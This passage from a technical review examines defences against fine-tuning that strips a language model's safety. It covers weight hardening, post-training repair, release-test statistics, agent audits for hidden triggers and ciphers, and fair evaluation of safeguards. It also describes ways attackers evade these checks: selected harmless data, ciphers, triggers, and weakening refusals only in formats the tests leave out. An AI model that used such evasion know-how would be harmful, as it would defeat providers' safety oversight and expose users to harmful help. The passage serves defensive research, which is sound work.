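$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi).$$

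The sharpness is the most that the loss on harmful answers could fall if the weights moved a distance of up to $\rho$. If that loss is 5 at the current weights and 3 at the worst point within that distance, the sharpness is 2. The developer reduces the sharpness while also training the model to refuse, which keeps the loss on harmful answers high.

Although the method learns from openly harmful data, flatness might also protect against harmless data. If a harmful answer's gradient is close to zero, the one-step formula predicts that a training step will barely change that answer's loss, whatever data the customer uploads. Nguyen and colleagues found that gradients were smaller on harmful examples than on ordinary ones after their hardening, whereas standard safety training had left the gradients on harmful examples large. However, the protection holds only near the starting weights, and training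 could still make refusals less likely even if the loss on harmful answers doesn't change.

The second part of Antibody works during the customer's job. For each example, it compares the probability of the customer's answer $a$ with that of a stock refusal:

$$r(x,a) = \log\frac{p_\theta(a\mid x)}{p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)}.$$

It then turns these scores into weights that sum to 1 within each batch, giving more influence to examples with higher scores. In a batch of two examples scoring 2 and −1, the first would get 95% of the weight at the method's default setting. An openly harmful example scores low because the aligned model is more likely to refuse than to comply.

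Selected harmless examples would probably get past this step. The aligned model refuses hardly any of the selected Alpaca prompts, so most should score well and keep their influence. The paper's supporting theory assumes that harmless training examples are too unlike harmful ones to change the loss on harmful data, but He and colleagues selected examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones.

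Another term prepares the model for some drift. During hardening, the developer moves a copy of the weights one step towards harmful answers and trains the model to refuse from that position. On mathematics data with 20% harmful examples, flatness alone cut the share of flagged answers from 23.9% to 13.0%. Reweighting brought it down to 4.4%, and the drift term brought it down to 1.2%.

The main comparison used Llama 2 and four tasks, and a fifth of each file was again openly harmful. The figures show how often a classifier flagged the model's answers to harmful requests.

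| Customer's task | Ordinary training | Vaccine | Booster | Lisa | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 36.3% | 44.2% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| News categories | 34.6% | 39.7% | 15.9% | 20.9% | 1.2% |
| School mathematics | 23.9% | 23.6% | 9.1% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| Open-ended instructions | 39.5% | 55.9% | 36.9% | 11.4% | 24.2% |

Antibody did best on the first three tasks. The last row is the most relevant to selected Alpaca examples because the tasks are of the same kind. In that row, nearly a quarter of the answers were still harmful with Antibody, and Lisa did better. That result comes from a single run with much longer training, so it may overstate Antibody's weakness.

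The one file without harmful data contained 1,000 mathematics problems. After training on it, the classifier flagged 2.1% of answers with ordinary training and 1.0% with Antibody. Ordinary training did hardly any damage for Antibody to prevent, so the result is weak evidence about how well Antibody works against harmless data that make a model less safe.

Earlier hardening methods have given very different results in different studies. Nguyen and colleagues found that Booster reduced flagged answers on Qwen2-7B from an average of 26.5% to 3.2%. In the *Safety Anchor* tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Booster reduced the average harmful score only from 68.95 to 61.08, and Vaccine reduced it to 62.80. The two studies used different models and test conditions, and hardening appears sensitive to the conditions. When Nguyen and colleagues trained for longer or at higher learning rates, Booster's protection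 weakened quickly, while Antibody's lasted until the learning rate was much higher. A provider that lets customers choose these settings would need to test the hardened model at the most aggressive settings it allows.

Antibody also takes more computing time than its description as a one-off investment suggests. The developer hardens the model only once, which took 5.8 hours on one processor, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training. But each customer's job also took 77% longer (0.46 hours instead of 0.26). Booster followed by Lisa protected Llama 2 and Qwen2 nearly as well, with averages below 2%, and did better than Antibody on Gemma 2 (2.7% against 4.7%).

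### Repairing the weights after training

Repair starts with an advantage that hardening lacks, because the provider can see exactly how the customer's data changed the weights. Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the history of the model to decide which part of that change to keep. In each layer, it subtracts the weights of the base model, which has had no safety training, from those of the aligned model:

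$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

It then projects the adapter's change $\Delta W$ towards the directions in which alignment had moved the weights:

$$\Delta W' = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|}\,\Delta W.$$

If the projected change to a layer is very different from the original change, the provider uses the projected one. Otherwise it keeps the original.

The method needs no harmful data because it uses the original alignment to define which weight changes are safe. This definition is not necessarily accurate, since the difference $V$ includes everything the model learned between the base and aligned versions, such as following instructions and holding a conversation. The projection also doesn't distinguish a change along $V$ from one in the opposite direction. If fine-tuning exactly reversed the alignment, so that $\Delta W = -V$, the projected change would still point against $V$.

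Hu and colleagues ran Safe LoRA with its default settings on Llama-3.1-8B. When the file contained openly harmful answers, attack success was 99% with the repair and 98% without it. With toxic conversations, the rates were 18% and 16%. With the obedience examples, the repair lowered the average from 75% to 62%, but its results varied too much for the provider to rely on that improvement, with a standard deviation of 29 points across five runs. The models did the customer's task about as well with the repair as without it, so a stronger projection might have kept task performance acceptable.

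Later methods treat repair as a problem of keeping as much of the customer's training as safety allows. Nguyen and colleagues describe one from 2025, Safe Delta, which adjusts the weight change to preserve task performance while limiting the total loss of safety. In outline, it looks for

$$\max_{\Delta'} \ \text{task performance}(\theta^* + \Delta') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{safety loss}(\theta^* + \Delta') \le c,$$

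where $c$ is the most safety that the provider is willing to lose. It then adds a correction to the weights to make up for some of the remaining loss. *CSULoRA*, whose name stands for "closest safe update", pursues a similar aim.

This kind of budget is better suited to harmless data than a fixed harmful direction is, because it depends on how the finished weights affect safety, not on whether the data looked harmful. Its success depends on how well the provider can estimate the safety loss. If the provider bases the estimate on a few openly harmful answers, the repair could leave in place the changes by which harmless examples weakened refusal.

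Repair is also easy to combine with testing. A provider can correct the weights, test the model, and apply a stronger correction if the model fails, without repeating the customer's training. But if the provider keeps adjusting the correction until the model passes, the model may refuse the harmful requests in the test but still answer others.

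## Testing the fine-tuned model and the safeguards

After training, the provider can measure how much refusal the new model has lost by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it answers. This *release test* can show whether the model will help with fraud, for example, even if the provider can't tell whether a list of savings tips was dangerous to train on. It avoids that problem, which defeats moderation, because the finished model already reflects everything that affects the damage.

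The test takes place after training, so it can't save the cost of training, and a failure doesn't identify which examples made the model unsafe. The test also measures only how the model responds to the requests it includes, so the choice of requests matters a great deal.

### What to measure

The requests should cover many kinds of harm, because fine-tuning doesn't weaken refusal evenly. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) combined 1,840 harmful requests from four sets, one of which covers 44 kinds of risk. They sent the requests to small Llama and Qwen models before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. They used one judge model to check whether each answer complied with the request and another, Llama Guard, to check whether it was harmful. The two measures did not match, and the apparent effect of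 fine-tuning also changed with the set of requests, so a provider with only one judge and one test set could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

The provider should also send the same requests to the aligned model, under the same conditions, and compare the results. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, it would flag six or seven out of 330 answers from a perfectly safe model. Without the comparison, the provider might blame the customer's data for those flags.

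The comparison stops correcting for the judge's mistakes if fine-tuning changes the form of the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained some models on multiple-choice science questions and others on yes/no questions. Many of these models then answered harmful requests with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. A customer's yes/no classifier could therefore fail a release test even though it gives no harmful help. The researchers found this problem by measuring the answers' coherence, and a provider could have staff read any flagged answers that score low on coherence.

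A model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests, so the provider also has to measure over-refusal and performance on the customer's task. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, a software library for testing and repairing fine-tuned models, score over-refusal separately, on harmless requests that sound alarming. For harmful requests, they average the refusal rate $RR_b$ over seven test sets:

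$$\overline{RR} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{b=1}^{7} RR_b.$$

The drop in this average from the aligned model to the fine-tuned one measures the damage, but a small drop can hide a serious failure on one kind of harm. If six rates stay at 98% and the seventh falls from 98% to 60%, the average falls by only 5.4 points. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a separate threshold for each kind of harm. Seth and colleagues themselves warn against treating a high average as certification.

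Some of the requests should imitate the format of the customer's training data, since Xiao and colleagues found that training on harmless lists makes a model especially likely to answer harmful requests for lists. The provider should also test every version that the customer can use. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and fell by the fifth, so a checkpoint from an early pass could be less safe than the final model that passed the test.

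### How much a passed test proves

Suppose a model answers none of $n$ harmful requests. If its true rate of harmful answers is $p$, the probability of this perfect result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the result allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 330 requests, $p$ is about 0.9%. A model with a perfect score could still answer roughly 900 out of every 100,000 harmful requests. The result is much weaker for any one kind of harm, because with 30 requests in a category and no failures, the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the provider would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

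This calculation treats the test requests as a random sample of the harmful requests the model will receive. Attackers rephrase a request until it works, so the limit applies only to requests like those in the test.

When both models answer some requests, the provider can look at the requests on which they differ. Suppose the aligned model answers 4 of 330 and the fine-tuned model answers 11, including 2 that both answer. The fine-tuned model has then answered 9 requests that the aligned model refused, and refused 2 that it answered. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of these 11 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least 9 going in the harmful direction would be

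$$\frac{55 + 11 + 1}{2^{11}} \approx 3.3\%.$$

The increase from 4 to 11 is therefore probably real, although both rates are low.

Repeated testing gives an unsafe model more chances to pass by luck. A model that answers 1% of harmful requests has a 3.6% chance of answering none of 330. If the provider retrains or repairs the model four times and the rate stays at 1%, the chance that at least one version passes is about 14%. Repairs aimed at the test requests would raise that chance further. A provider can guard against this by using one set of requests while adjusting the model and a fresh set for the final decision.

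### Behaviour that appears only under special inputs

Some fine-tuned models behave well until a prompt contains a particular phrase, instruction or code. Egler and colleagues tested one model trained on obedience examples like those of 2023. It gave harmful answers to 10% of the test requests under an ordinary system prompt and 84% under the system prompt from its training data. Another model, which had learned a cipher, refused harmful requests in plain English but answered about 49% of them when the tester encoded them in the cipher.

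In GradShield, Hu and colleagues treat the safety test as a gold standard and don't consider hidden triggers or ciphers that could get past it. That is reasonable for a study of filtering, but a provider that relied on GradShield would need some other protection against triggers.

Attacks that use harmless examples selected for their damaging effect are easier to catch at this stage. In the studies by He and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues, standard lists of harmful requests revealed the damage without a secret phrase. A release test should therefore catch a severe data-selection attack even when every check on the data misses it. The test could still miss mild damage, or damage limited to subjects and formats it doesn't cover.

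### An agent that audits the whole job

A provider could look for triggers by reading the training data and then testing the model with whatever looks suspicious. Egler and colleagues gave this work to an auditing agent, a language model that can use tools and choose its next steps. The agent had access to the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model.

The agent had six tools. It could read individual examples, request a summary of the whole file, send the same prompt to both models to compare their answers, and run code, for instance to decode a cipher. It could also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, or a version of that test modified to use a system prompt, trigger or cipher it had found in the data. After investigating, the agent gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

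Egler and colleagues fine-tuned eight adversarial models and five benign ones through OpenAI's service. Seven of the attacks were two based on system prompts, two ciphers, insecure code with and without a trigger, and subliminal learning from a misaligned teacher. In the eighth, 1% of an otherwise ordinary file was adversarial. The benign jobs used the general instruction sets Alpaca and HelpSteer, questions about proteins, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

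OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack files. In the file that mixed 1% adversarial examples with ordinary HelpSteer data, it flagged 10.75% of the HelpSteer data but none of the adversarial examples.

Claude Sonnet 4 audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of audits of adversarial models that raised an alarm when the researchers set the threshold to allow a given rate of false alarms.

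| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and model queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, model queries and modified test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits and a lead auditor, with training data and model queries | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

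The best detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 56.2%, with at least some detections of every attack. The modified test helped a lot because it let the agent test the model with a cipher or trigger from the training file. Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect because an auditor can find little evidence in number sequences.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain. Each comes from 100 audits, so 1% means one false alarm. The true rate could be nearly 5% even if the audits were independent, and they weren't fully independent because they covered only five benign jobs. A provider receives thousands of different files, so five jobs are too few to predict how often the agent would wrongly flag an honest customer.

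None of the attacks used harmless examples picked from an ordinary dataset for their damaging effect. The closest case was fine-tuning on the full Alpaca dataset, which Egler and colleagues counted as benign. In one audit, the agent got the Alpaca model to answer a harmful request that the original model refused. Flagging that model would count as a false alarm in the study, though a provider might well want to know about the damage.

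Reading the file would probably help the agent much less against a data-selection attack than it did with ciphers, because the selected examples look ordinary. The agent would have to rely on testing the models, and a large release test might do that more efficiently and consistently than the agent.

An audit using only the training data and model queries took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tuning job. The configuration that detected 56.2% used more tools and cost more. The version with a lead auditor would probably cost at least $10, because it starts with ten audits. An attacker could write training examples meant to mislead the auditor. Egler and colleagues tried to distract it and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

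*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) audits a fine-tuned model by comparing its outputs with the base model's. An audit takes about 0.2 to 0.55 hours on one processor if the base model's outputs are already stored, and 2.7 hours if they aren't. *CANARY* (2026) aims to detect harmful training at levels too low for classifiers that use only outputs. Its result comes from synthetic medical advice, so it doesn't show whether the method would detect damage from harmless data.

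### Filters on the deployed model

The provider can also run a content filter on every request to the fine-tuned model and every answer it gives. The filter is much better suited to this job than to screening training data, because it only has to recognise instructions for fraud when the damaged model writes them. It works the same way whatever the training data were.

How much harm gets through still depends on the model. If the filter blocks 90% of harmful answers, users will receive harmful answers to 6% of harmful requests from a model that answers 60% of them, but to only 0.1% from a model that answers 1%. The filter's mistakes also affect every user of the model, and encoded answers may get past it.

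The provider can filter a model's inputs and outputs only while it hosts the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that people who have the weights can use the model directly, without any such controls. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can add a filter, but a customer who downloads the model can run it without one.

### A fair test of a safeguard

A fair test should first establish that there is damage to prevent. Let $A$ be the attack success rate. The share of the damage that a safeguard prevents is

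$$\frac{A_{\text{unprotected}} - A_{\text{protected}}}{A_{\text{unprotected}} - A_{\text{aligned}}}.$$

If the aligned model answers 2% of harmful requests, the unprotected model 60% and the protected model 10%, the safeguard has prevented 86% of the increase. If the unprotected model answers only 3%, the same calculation is nearly meaningless, because a few answers could change the result completely.

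The test needs random harmless data to show how the safeguard handles ordinary customers, and selected harmless data to show how it handles an attack. Researchers should select the examples again for each model, because examples that damage one model don't always damage another.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few direct tests of a safeguard against selected harmless data. The team fine-tuned a Llama 2 model that its developers had hardened with RepNoise, using 100 Alpaca examples selected by the method of He and colleagues. The model largely regained its willingness to answer harmful requests. The result covers one hardening method on an old model, but it is better evidence about selected data than the many tests that use openly harmful data.

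Chance can also decide whether a safeguard appears to work. RepNoise's original tests presented the training examples in a fixed order. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled them and repeated the test five times on openly harmful data. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. An attacker can submit a job several times and keep the most harmful model, so researchers should report the worst run as well as the average. If five runs had attack success rates of 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 48%, the average would be 14%, but the attacker could keep the model with the 48% rate.

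Averaging over different kinds of training can also hide the attacks that work. The reported result for TAR, another hardening method, is an average over 28 versions of an attack. Only two of the 28 trained an adapter, and those two largely broke the protection.

Results also depend on the test's format, scoring and choice of examples. TAR was supposed to remove knowledge about biological weapons, and on a multiple-choice test an early version scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Qi, Wei and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%. They also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test examples had appeared in its training data, which could make the protection look more general than it was.

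*TamperBench* (Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a common test for this field, applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. It counted only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on that test, down from 59%, which would have made it much less useful to an attacker. The score also matters when judging safeguards. TAR reduced the worst harmfulness somewhat, but the protected model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the unprotected one.

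Every model in the main comparison became highly harmful under at least one setting. Hardening worked better when the training was less severe. After harmless fine-tuning, a hardened Llama 3 model scored 0.26 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version. After a search for better settings, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a weakened attack, but neither version of the method withstood the full-strength attack. Hossain and colleagues did not test harmless examples selected for their damaging effect.

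Results from one model may not hold for another, even when both were trained the same way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared 150 models built from 75 pretraining runs on the same data. The same prompt format worked best against both models in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. A fair test should therefore include several current models from different developers, and a provider should still repeat the test on its own model.

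Finally, the test needs to include an attacker who adapts to the particular safeguard, for example by looking for damaging examples that a screen scores as safe. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning can fail against simpler attacks that their developers had not tested.

Qi, Wei and colleagues think a safeguard can be useful without passing all these tests. One that protects only honest customers from accidental damage is worth having, provided its developers test it for that purpose and don't claim it does more.

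### One job through all the layers

An invented job shows how the layers might work together. All the figures below are illustrative, including the costs and success rates.

A customer uploads 2,000 examples: 1,680 ordinary, 300 safety-degrading and 20 openly harmful. Training on the whole file for four passes costs $120, or 6 cents per example. The aligned model answers 1% of harmful requests.

| Step | What happens | Extra cost | Harmful requests answered |
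|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | The provider trains on the whole file | None | 60% |
| Moderation | Removes 19 openly harmful and 8 ordinary examples | Under $1 | 50% |
| Effect-based screening | Removes the last openly harmful example, 180 safety-degrading ones and 167 ordinary ones | $30 | 25% |
| Safety examples | Adds 181, or 10% of the new file | $11 | 6% |
| Gentler training | Raises the learning rate gradually | None | 4% |
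| First release test | Finds 13 harmful answers to 330 requests; the limit is 6 | $5 | Not released |
| Retraining | Raises the number of safety examples to 406, or 20% of the file | $122 | About 1.2% |
| Second release test | Finds 4 harmful answers to 330 fresh requests | $5 | About 1.2% |
| Audit | Finds no sign of a trigger or cipher | $10 | About 1.2% |
| Filter in use | Blocks 90% of harmful answers | A small charge per request | About 0.12% |

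(For the steps before the first release test, the last column gives the rate if the provider stopped there and trained the model.)

Moderation does little because most of the damaging examples look harmless. The screen removes more than half of them but leaves 120 in the file. The safety examples then cut the rate at which the model answers harmful requests by about three-quarters. The first release test is also effective, since a model that answers 4% of harmful requests would have only about a 2% chance of staying within the limit.

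Together, the safeguards add about $183 to the cost of a $120 job, not including the cost of the filter. The honest part of the file loses 175 examples, about a tenth of its total. The extra safety examples might also raise refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 9%, which the customer may notice more than the missing data. Processing an honest customer's file would usually cost less if the provider followed GradShield's order and screened the data only after the fine-tuned model failed a test.

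The second test produced four harmful answers out of 330, or 1.2%, but the true rate could be nearly 3%. If the true rate is 1.2%, 10,000 harmful requests would produce about 120 harmful answers, and about 12 of those would get past the filter. Without any safeguards, users would receive 6,000 harmful answers.

A customer who knew about the screen might choose 300 damaging examples with low scores. If the screen removed only 30 of them, the model might still answer 20% of harmful requests after the other safeguards were applied. It would then give about 66 harmful answers in the release test and clearly fail. The provider could reject the job without knowing which examples were responsible.

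A more careful attacker might weaken the model's refusals only in a format that the test leaves out. Suppose the model answers 1% of the test requests but 40% of harmful requests in that format. It would pass the test, and 4% of the harmful requests in that format would still produce a harmful answer after filtering. The provider would be most likely to notice if it saw an unusual number of blocked answers from one customer's model, which would give it reason to test that model again.
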